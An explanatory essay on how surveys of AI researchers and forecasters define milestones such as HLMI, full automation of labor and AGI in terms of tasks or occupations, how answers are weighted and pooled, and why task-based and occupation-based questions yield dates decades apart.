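# Defining tasks and jobs, and weighting respondents, in surveys on AI timelines

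## What a survey on AI timelines asks and how it reaches one answer

Surveys on AI timelines collect forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a described level of ability, most often the level at which machines could do the work that people now do for pay. The organizers ask many people, usually AI researchers, the same questions and combine the answers into a probability for each future year. Outsiders mostly hear about a single number, the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level.

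Respondents estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, called the milestone, which organizers can word in terms of tasks or occupations. A task is a piece of work with a describable result, such as translating a text or folding laundry. An occupation is a paid job, such as surgeon or truck driver, and usually combines many tasks with some open-ended responsibilities. The wording matters a good deal. In 2023, one group of AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Organizers also have to decide how much each person's answer should count. They can weight all respondents equally or give more weight to those they have some reason to trust more.

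### One respondent, from invitation to result

Suppose a researcher published a paper at a machine-learning conference in 2022. In October 2023 she receives an email inviting her to take the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers wrote that year to every author from five conferences and one journal whose contact details they could find, around 20,000 people in all. They offered $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." They kept the description vague because mentioning risk might have attracted people worried about it and put off everyone else. The researcher is among the roughly 15% of those invited who took part.

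The survey has more questions than a respondent would answer in its 15 minutes, so software assigns each person a random subset. Some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ..." The instructions tell them to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) will arrive, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave estimates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

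The respondent now has to give the number of years until there is a 10% chance that HLMI has arrived, then a 50% chance, then a 90% chance. Suppose she types 5, 20 and 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw data and found that these were the median answers among people who got this version of the question. Counted from 2023, her answers mean a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073.

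Each pair of a year and a probability is a point on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. Her curve implies a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between 2028 and 2043, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2073 or never. Such a curve can rise or stay level, but it cannot fall, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, discarded 12 responses in which the probabilities did not rise with time.

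She answered fixed-probabilities questions, in which the organizers set the probabilities and she supplied the years. Half of the respondents instead got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way, but the two versions produced different answers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years among respondents who supplied years, while those who supplied probabilities gave a median of 30% for 20 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues saw the same effect in the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

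The respondent's three numbers don't cover every year, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to them, which gives a probability for other years, such as 2035 or 2060. As Adamczewski points out, she never sees this curve; she only types numbers into text fields. The analysts then pool many people's curves into one. In the ESPAI, they do this by averaging the curves at each year. The pooled curve from the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

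Her answer has little effect on that result. If she had put 90% on 2043 instead of 50%, the pooled probability for that year would have gone up by about 0.02 percentage points. The headline year also doesn't show how far apart the respondents were. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, a respondent near the early end (the 15th percentile) answered 7 and one near the late end (the 85th percentile) answered 50.

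### The main surveys

The surveys that come up most often in this field are these:

- 2012/13: Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, questioned researchers in AI or the theory of AI, by invitation only.
- 2016: The first ESPAI went to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 responded.
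- 2019: Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. They also went back to the 2016 respondents and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys.
- 2022: The second ESPAI, again among NeurIPS and ICML authors, had 738 respondents.
- 2023: The third ESPAI widened the pool to six venues and had 2,778 respondents.
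- 2024: The fourth ESPAI had 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published at top AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.
- From June 2025: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its members every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and 1,400 members of the American public.

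The dates from these surveys aren't directly comparable because each survey defines its milestone differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." Grace, Salvatier and colleagues started from that definition and made it much more demanding by replacing most professions with every task and requiring machines to be cheaper too. They noted that surveys with weaker definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about an intermediate milestone, in which machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A later date in one survey than in another may therefore come from a stricter milestone rather than more skeptical respondents.

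The surveys also differ in whom they ask. For most of this period, "expert" meant someone with a recent paper at a machine-learning conference. LEAP is the only survey on this list that includes economists and policy specialists. It is also the only one that questions the same people every month, which makes it possible to record how well each of them forecasts.

### Why it matters whose answer counts

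Most published results use equal weighting, in which every respondent counts the same. The alternative is credibility weighting, which gives more weight to respondents who have stronger credentials, have thought harder about the question, or have made accurate forecasts in the past. Credibility weighting based only on measured accuracy is called performance weighting.

Three forecasters might put the chance of reaching some milestone by 2035 at 10%, 30% and 80%. Their pooled answer is a weighted average, which is found by multiplying each answer by its weight and adding the products, with weights that sum to one.

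| Weight on the 10% answer | Weight on the 30% answer | Weight on the 80% answer | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 58% |

The respondents' views are the same in every row, but a reader of the second row would call the milestone unlikely by 2035, while a reader of the third would call it more likely than not.

The spread in this example is realistic. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles were 4% and 75%, by Adamczewski's count. The weights would hardly matter if the forecasters disagreed less. If the three had said 35%, 40% and 45%, the same two sets of unequal weights would give 37.5% and 42.5%. In a large survey, giving extra weight to a few hundred respondents judged more credible also won't change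 the average much unless their views, as a group, differ from everyone else's.

Credibility weights differ from the weights that pollsters routinely apply, which correct for who happened to respond and aren't based on whose judgment is better. When the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans about AI, it weighted the public's answers by gender, race, education, party and other factors so that the sample would resemble the adult population. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts but left their answers unweighted, because no definitive figures exist on the makeup of the AI expert population. Organizers of any expert survey who want a representative sample face the same problem, even before they consider whose answers are more credible.

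Equal weighting also involves a judgment about credibility, because the organizers choose whom to invite and everyone they leave out gets a weight of zero. In the ESPAI, a doctoral student with one conference paper gets the same weight as a famous professor, while a labor economist who has studied automation for decades gets none unless she has also published at one of the venues the survey draws from. There may be good reasons for this rule, which is transparent and keeps the organizers from picking their friends.

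### Why the wording and the weights belong together

The most direct evidence that a forecaster deserves extra weight is a record of good forecasts. Part of such a record is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A person who gives 80% to each of fifty events is well calibrated at that level if about forty of them happen. A single forecast cannot show calibration. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2043, the researcher who gave it a 50% chance by then will have been neither right nor wrong, and nobody choosing weights today can wait that long.

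A respondent's track record would have to come from questions that can be checked sooner, and the ESPAI contains some. Each respondent also estimates when four narrower tasks will be feasible for AI, drawn from a list of 39 that includes folding laundry and assembling LEGO from instructions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted early on that respondents expected many of the 2016 milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. But four tasks are very few to judge a person by, and the wording makes the forecasts hard to score. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. If no lab chooses to, there may be no demonstration, and two honest judges could score the same forecast differently.

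Loose wording causes problems even before anyone scores the forecasts. Suppose one respondent takes "every task" to mean the separate steps of a job, and another takes it to include running a hospital. Their dates may be decades apart even if they fully agree about how the technology will develop. An analyst who gives one of them more weight is also favoring that respondent's reading of the question, probably without knowing it.

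LEAP's organizers chose questions that events can settle. One set uses a benchmark from METR, an organization that measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Length means the hours of work a human expert would need. In spring 2026, the organizers asked how long the longest task at 80% success would be by the end of the year, with 1.5 hours as the starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The organizers also asked when the figure would have a 50% chance of reaching eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, so the answer differs by up to nine years depending on which group one believes.

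The question about the end of 2026 can be checked about eight months after the survey opened, and the outcome will give some evidence about whom to trust on the eight-hour question. It will probably help little in comparing the groups, whose medians differed by at most half an hour, but more in comparing individuals within them. Such an easily checked question covers little, because eight-hour software tasks are a small part of what people do for a living. Someone who forecasts them well may have no special insight into when machines could replace a nurse or a site manager.

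## Writing a milestone in terms of tasks or occupations

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, using an unusually detailed definition. The AI system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is performance in 2025.

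Nearly every phrase there settles a point that other surveys settle differently or leave open. The writer of a milestone must choose a unit of work (tasks, occupations or, as here, both), how much of that work machines must cover, and which humans they must match. The writer must also decide how to treat cost and physical work, which year's workers set the standard, whether the system must exist or only be possible, and what to exempt. Each respondent makes any choice the writer leaves open, so the survey's result mixes several milestones.

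### What each choice decides

Müller and Bostrom asked about "most" occupations. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they conceded that they should perhaps have explained whether they meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. Under the first meaning, a profession with a thousand members counts as much as one with ten million.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used tasks instead. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks, which they defined as all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay. In their scheme, a job consists of tasks, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Each unique task counts once, however many people do it, so answering a customer's phone call counts as much as tuning a church organ.

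Zhang and colleagues wrote their milestone in terms of economically relevant tasks, which they defined as any tasks in O*NET, a widely used dataset of the tasks that current occupations require. Respondents could, in principle, look up the list. The definition of HLMI includes the phrase "every task" without referring to a list.

The human comparator has also caused confusion. Müller and Bostrom compared machines with a typical human, and one expert reasonably replied that they could not say what a typical human is. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine that only matched one would be useless in an operating room. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing machines with the median person paid to do the task. For HLMI and FAOL, machines must do better than "human workers," which could mean the average worker or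 every worker. In fields where the best people far outperform the average, such as mathematics, machines could reach these two levels years apart.

A reference year keeps the standard fixed. Zhang and colleagues used the workers of 2019, and LEAP's organizers used those of 2025. Without a reference year, a machine in 2035 might have to beat programmers who use a slightly older version of it, and "every task" would include tasks that nobody does yet.

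Milestones differ in how strictly they limit cost, and some set no limit. HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than people. If a worker costs $40 an hour, a system that costs $100 an hour fails both definitions but falls within LEAP's limit of $200. How much this difference matters depends on how fast prices fall. A system that starts at five times a worker's cost becomes cheaper than the worker in about 2.3 years if its price halves every year, and in about 15 years if its price falls by 10% a year.

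LEAP's definition excludes mainly physical occupations and the physical tasks within the remaining occupations, so it counts an architect's drawings but not visits to the building site. HLMI and FAOL include plumbing and surgery, which need capable robots as well as capable software. Two forecasters who agree about software can still disagree by decades about HLMI if one of them is pessimistic about robots.

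The ESPAI tells respondents to think about feasibility, whereas LEAP's system must be on sale, so a model that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count. Zhang and colleagues also required more than feasibility for their narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. They asked when AI would have "achieved and made public" each one, because that is easier to verify. Nobody can achieve what isn't feasible, so this wording can make a correct date later but not earlier. For example, no AI had beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds as of 2022, but Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that the feat was already feasible and that no large lab had tried. Despite the stricter wording, their respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones that the two surveys shared, so researchers had become more optimistic about those.

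Surveys commonly exempt some work from the milestone in one of two ways. The ESPAI exempts only those *aspects* of a task or occupation that intrinsically favor humans, while Zhang and colleagues exempted whole *tasks* that law or culture reserves for humans. Both give jury service as an example. If the law says that only a human doctor may sign a prescription, Zhang and colleagues' rule exempts the task, but the ESPAI's arguably does not, because nothing about choosing the right drug favors a human as such.

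The writer also has to decide whether one system must do everything. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines "collectively," so a collection of specialized programs would qualify. LEAP's definition refers to a single system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about both, and the median respondent expected a single broad system to reach 90% of tasks seven and a half years later than a collection of narrow ones.

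A milestone's name can affect who answers a survey and how. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" because existing terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity," would have linked their questionnaire to particular groups. They also avoided "human-level intelligence," an elusive notion that they thought provokes resistance.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, instead defines one milestone by a company's preference. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an Automated Coder arrives when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

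The table sets these wordings side by side. "None" means that the published definition contains no such condition.

| Milestone | What machines must do | Human comparator | Cost limit | Physical work | Status required | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom's wording (2012/13) | Most professions | Typical human | None | Included | Exists | None |
| HLMI, ESPAI wording | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Feasible | Aspects that favor humans intrinsically |
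| FAOL, ESPAI wording | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Feasible | Aspects that favor humans intrinsically |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median paid person, 2019 | None | Included | Exists | Tasks reserved for humans by law or culture |
| Share of human tasks (2018) | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | Typical human | None | Included | Feasible | None |
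| AGI, LEAP (2026) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, 2025 | Five times human cost | Excluded | On sale | None |
| Automated Coder (2026) | Software engineering at an AI company | The company's own engineers without AI | None | Not relevant | Company would rather keep the AI | None |
| TED-AI (April 2026) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None | Excluded | Exists | None |

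No two rows are the same, and some organizations define their own milestones inconsistently. In the post that reports LEAP's results, a footnote dates the AGI milestone to the year when AI on the market beats "the top human performance" at nearly all work that isn't physical. This raises the comparator from the 90th percentile to the very best and omits the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's later forecast, describes TED-AI in one place as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and in another as able to automate all white-collar work. It evidently treats these as equivalent, but a survey that put the two phrases to different respondents might well get different dates.

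### Three occupations, thirty tasks

A small invented economy shows how much a milestone's wording alone can change its date. The economy has three occupations, A, B and C, each with ten tasks, and everyone knows exactly when machines will be able to do each task. By 2030, machines can do all of A's tasks, nine of B's and six of C's. They can do B's last task in 2032 and C's remaining four one each in 2034, 2038, 2045 and 2060.

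| Year | A | B | C | All tasks | Wording first met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 25 of 30 (83%) | "Most tasks" (by this year at the latest) |
| 2032 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 of 30 (87%) | "Most occupations" |
| 2034 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 27 of 30 (90%) | "At least 90% of all tasks" |
| 2038 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 of 30 (93%) | "Over 90% of all tasks" |
| 2045 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 29 of 30 (97%) | "90% of tasks in every occupation" |
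| 2060 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 (100%) | "Every task" and "every occupation" |

"Most occupations" comes true in 2032 and "every occupation" in 2060. Five forecasters with perfect foresight could therefore give five different dates simply because they were answering different questions. Changing "at least 90%" to "over 90%" shifts the date by four years in this example, but would make almost no difference in a real economy with thousands of tasks.

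The choice between 90% of all tasks and 90% of the tasks in every occupation matters more. Under the first definition, the milestone arrives in 2034, because finished work in A and B makes up for unfinished work in C. Under the second, it arrives in 2045, when C, the last occupation to get there, reaches 90%.

The ambiguity that Müller and Bostrom regretted is larger still, since one undefined word can shift the date by thirty years. Machines have taken over two of the three occupations by 2032. But if 60% of all workers are in C, machines can't do the jobs that most people have until 2060. If 60% are in A instead, machines can do them by 2030.

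A percentage of tasks also depends on how finely the work is divided. Suppose an analyst splits each of A's ten tasks into two smaller ones. The economy then has 40 tasks, machines can do 37 of them by 2034, and "over 90% of all tasks" comes true four years earlier, even though the machines' abilities are the same. This is a reason to name a published list of tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, even if the list has faults.

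This economy reaches the "every task" and "every occupation" milestones at the same time because each occupation consists only of its ten tasks. Real occupations may or may not be like that, but survey respondents don't seem to treat them that way.

### The last few tasks

A forecast for a milestone that covers every task or occupation is a forecast of when machines will be able to do the hardest one. In the toy economy, machines can do 29 of the 30 tasks by 2045, but the milestone isn't reached until 2060, when they can do the last one.

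The same effect appears when dates are uncertain. Take an occupation with 20 tasks and suppose that by some year each is automatable with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are automatable is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. The probability that at least 18 are is the sum of three cases:

- no task is missing: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358
- exactly one is missing: 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.377
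- exactly two are missing: 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.189

(The 190 is the number of ways to pick two tasks out of 20.) The total is about 0.92. A forecaster with these beliefs should think it unlikely that every task will be automatable by that year, but very likely that at least 90% will be. The gap between these two probabilities grows with the number of tasks. For an even chance that all tasks are automatable, each must have a probability of about 0.966 if there are 20 independent tasks, and 0.9993 if there are 1,000.

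Real tasks are correlated. Better robot hands would help with laundry, surgery and wiring, and a general slowdown in research would delay all three. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress is fast and each task is automatable with probability 0.99, and a 10% chance that progress is slow and that probability is 0.59. Any single task still has a probability of 0.95 overall. But the probability for all 20 rises from 0.36 to about 0.74, while the probability for at least 18 falls from 0.92 to about 0.90. If the tasks were perfectly correlated, so that machines could do either all of them or none, both probabilities would be 0.95 and the choice between "every" and "90%" would make no difference.

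Dependence can also work the other way. If exactly one task always remains for people, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the one, then each task still has a probability of 0.95, but the probability is zero for all 20 and one for at least 18. So a survey team cannot work out a respondent's view of "every task" from her views of the separate tasks. It has to ask her directly, or ask how she thinks the tasks depend on one another.

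Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested the effect of coverage most directly, because they put several levels of it to the same people. These are the median answers, in years from 2018, from a survey that 164 people completed:

| Share of paid tasks | Kind of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Narrow systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 |
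| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Narrow systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For narrow systems, the median date for an even chance was fifteen years later for 90% of tasks than for 50%, and another twenty-five years later for 99%. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers interpreted as "never." All fifteen did so for 99% of tasks, but only five did for 50%.

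The questions appeared in ascending order, so respondents could see that each was harder than the last, which probably helped keep their answers consistent. It's less clear that people respond to coverage when they see only one wording. Zhang and colleagues' definition was looser than the ESPAI's in both coverage and cost, yet it produced an even chance by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when they analyzed both in the same way. The surveys took place three years apart with mostly different people, so other differences could have hidden a real effect of the wording. A survey team that wants to know how much its respondents' dates depend on the last few tasks should copy the 2018 design and ask the same people about two or three levels.

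### Asking what a company would rather lose

In the Automated Coder test, an employer compares going without its software engineers to going without the AI. The test needs no percentages or task lists, because the employer takes into account everything the engineers do, including work that a list would miss. However, the milestone it defines is easy to misread.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three thresholds by how removing the people would affect a sector's output. At *adequacy*, machines alone can produce something, however little. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output. Computer chess has reached supremacy. Despite its machinery, farming hasn't reached adequacy, because the tractors would stand still without people.

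Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a month with both its engineers and its AI, but would make 30 without the AI and 40 without the engineers. It would rather lose the engineers, so it has passed parity and, leaving wages aside, the Automated Coder test. But losing them would cut its progress by 60%. The blog post points out that people will probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks when a sector first reaches parity. The post's author once defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where firing the whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. To meet that definition, this company would have to make more than 75 units a month without its staff.

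The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes the Automated Coder as "full automation of coding." Many readers will take that to mean engineers have nothing left to contribute, which would be close to supremacy. A survey using the short phrase might get a later date than one using the full test.

A company may also prefer to lay off its engineers partly because they are expensive, so its preference reflects wages as well as ability. Lifland and colleagues place another of their milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher bar than a comparison with the company's existing staff. In both tests the people work without AI, although a real company could use both people and AI.

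No company is likely to carry out either experiment. The blog post makes the same point about adequacy, saying that nobody would hand research over to AI when it could only just manage. The choice of threshold still matters, especially for people who expect AI to automate AI research soon. The post guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. On those guesses, AI will automate AI research in two, four or five years, depending on the threshold. This fits the post's warning that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast.

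### What speaks for each unit

The best argument for defining milestones as tasks is that people can check whether AI can do them. Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." Someone could test that in an afternoon with a robot, some shirts and a few store employees, but testing whether a machine can replace a surgeon would take longer. Tasks can also be used to measure partial progress. The 2018 respondents thought that AI could already do a median of 21.5% of human tasks and would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A count of fully automated occupations might have stayed near zero throughout that period.

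The tasks that are easiest to check tend to be the least informative about the economy. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that would have a large impact, be easy for respondents to understand, and be plausible to check against events, but concluded that they could not have all three at once. Folding laundry is easy to understand and check, but reaching that milestone would have a modest impact. Reaching "over 90% of economically relevant tasks" would have an enormous impact, but checking it would take thousands of tests.

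Occupations include work that a list of tasks tends to omit. A list for a hospital pharmacist might contain checking doses, preparing infusions and answering patients' questions. The pharmacist also notices that two doctors have ordered drugs that don't mix, decides which doctor to call first, and is responsible if a patient is harmed. An analyst can add "coordinate with doctors" to the list, but that item doesn't describe a specific result on which a machine could be scored. A machine might pass a test on every listed task and still be unable to run the pharmacy, because running it also requires recognizing which task is needed next.

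The definitions themselves show how hard it is to keep tasks and occupations separate. When Grace and colleagues explain full automation of labor, they write that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task," which treats the whole occupation as one large task. Respondents are also told to ignore anything in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and they may disagree about whether that includes answering for mistakes. A respondent who thinks it does will leave out much of what distinguishes an occupation from its list of tasks. One who thinks a machine, or the company behind it, could carry that responsibility will include it, and so will forecast the date of a different event.

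A milestone written in terms of occupations also ignores partial automation, and occupations change. When machines take over half of a job, employers may give the remaining work to fewer people or add new duties to it, so the occupation a respondent had in mind no longer exists in that form. A reference year helps with this too, although neither HLMI nor FAOL has one.

Some writers keep tasks as the unit but also describe how the system should carry them out. A definition of powerful AI in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* requires a system that can take on work lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it by itself "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary." This covers much of what an occupation involves beyond a list of tasks, and an employer could test it by assigning the system a two-week project. It also adds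 a new matter of opinion, since respondents have to decide how a smart employee would behave.

Tasks are the better unit for a question that the survey team hopes to score, provided that the wording names a list of tasks, a human comparator and a year. They are probably too narrow on their own for a question about whether employers will still need people. LEAP's definition combines the two units. It covers every non-physical occupation, so that no field drops out, and requires 90% of the tasks in each, so that one hard task can't delay the milestone. However, the remaining 10% may matter most. In the toy economy, occupation C meets the 90% threshold in 2045, but a person keeps its last task until 2060. If that task is to supervise the other nine and take responsibility for them, C still needs people for fifteen years after the milestone.

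## Why questions about all tasks and all occupations get different dates

AI Impacts decides at random which ESPAI respondents date HLMI and which date FAOL. This matters because researchers' backgrounds affect their forecasts. In the first three rounds, for instance, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the two groups, so a large difference between the groups' dates must come from what the organizers asked. These are the years by which the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance, as Grace and colleagues report them:

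| Round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Other versions of these figures differ by a few years. A table in the paper's preprint has 2138 as the FAOL date from the 2016 survey, and Adamczewski got 2110 when he recomputed the date from the 2023 survey. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts posted the full report in September 2026. AI Impacts' announcement has "sooner than we thought" in its title but gives no date for either milestone.

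### Why the order is puzzling

An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation can be automated too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier if some tasks belong to no existing occupation. This means the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as that of HLMI. In the 2023 results, however, the pooled probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL didn't reach 20% until 2051.

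A weakness of the argument is that a machine might do each of the hospital pharmacist's tasks and still be unable to do the job. Knowing which task to do next could count as a task, but it is unclear from the HLMI definition how broadly to read "task".

Most people who have written about the gap accept the argument anyway. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* described FAOL as "conceptually similar" to HLMI and conceded that leaving the FAOL answers out of the headline forecast biased it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, called occupations "just bundles of tasks" and found no clear reason for the later FAOL date. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect AI to become better than people at everything and then go largely unused for generations, even while it does the AI research.

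### The gap in the raw answers

The gap appears in the numbers that respondents typed in 2023, so fitting curves and averaging them did not create it. The table, from Adamczewski's reanalysis, shows how many years respondents thought it would take to reach each probability. The ranges run from the 15th to the 85th percentile.

| Probability | HLMI: median | HLMI: range | FAOL: median | FAOL: range |
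|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 to 20 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 to 50 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 to 100 | 100 | 35 to 500 |

The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, but only about 15% of respondents gave a date that early for FAOL. The gap also appears among respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Their median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

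The analysis does affect the size of the gap, especially at high probabilities. In the pooled forecasts, FAOL comes 10 years after HLMI at the 10% level (2037 against 2027) and more than 700 years after it at the 80% level (2843 against 2110). The median answers in the table are far less than 700 years apart. Some respondents put FAOL extremely late, and the average of all respondents' curves can't reach 80% until some of those late curves have risen.

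The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks because it depends partly on extrapolation. Respondents who got fixed years gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead, and their median for that last date was 10%. Most of them never gave a probability as high as 50%, so the year in which they would reach it comes from extending the curves fitted to their answers.

Adamczewski found that individual probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 bunch near zero and near one, more so than those for HLMI. Widely spread dates can produce this bunching, so it doesn't necessarily mean that there are two camps, one of which takes FAOL to be HLMI under another name. A person whose even-odds year is 2043 may be almost certain by 2100, while a person whose year is 2223 may still be close to zero. Relative to their size, the FAOL dates weren't much more spread out than the HLMI dates. The 85th-percentile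 answer for the number of years until an even chance was ten times the 15th-percentile answer for FAOL and about seven times for HLMI.

### Testing the explanations

Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when four single occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Their answers help a good deal in choosing among the explanations. The table shows the median probability that each occupation would be automatable by 2043, among respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years. The figure for AI researchers comes from 80,000 Hours and the others from Adamczewski.

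| What machines can do by 2043 | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The job of a retail salesperson | 50% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 30% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 10% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2% |

Respondents gave "every task" three times the probability they gave the job of AI researcher, even though "every task" ought to include whatever AI researchers do. This is the only inconsistency here, since automating every occupation should be less likely than automating any single one. The puzzle doesn't depend on the words "all occupations," because it appears even when respondents consider a single demanding job, in this case their own.

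The late date for AI research counts against the idea that people read "task" as mental work and "occupation" as mental and physical work together. Under that reading, slow progress in robotics would delay FAOL but not HLMI, yet AI research needs little robotics. The list of 39 narrower tasks also included physical ones, such as folding laundry and wiring a house, so some respondents had seen that a task could be physical. And the tasks that respondents expected AI to master last included proving publishable theorems and writing a machine-learning paper. Robotics may help to explain why surgeons came late, but it can't account for most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

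Another explanation is that respondents dated the adoption of machines instead of the feasibility of automation. The name "full automation of labor" suggests an event in the economy, and 80,000 Hours speculates that respondents pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines had become better at everything. Both definitions included instructions to ignore adoption and any intrinsic advantage of being human, but people skim instructions. Still, respondents gave earlier dates for salespeople than for AI researchers. If adoption were the main reason, one would expect the opposite order, because many customers may want to deal with a person, whereas AI companies would be eager to automate their own research.

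Adoption could still affect the dates given for the last occupations. FAOL respondents had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and sorting their answers would be an easy way to test this. If most named priests, judges or politicians, they were probably thinking about whether society would accept machines in those roles. Answers that were mostly mathematicians or surgeons would suggest they were thinking about what machines will be able to do.

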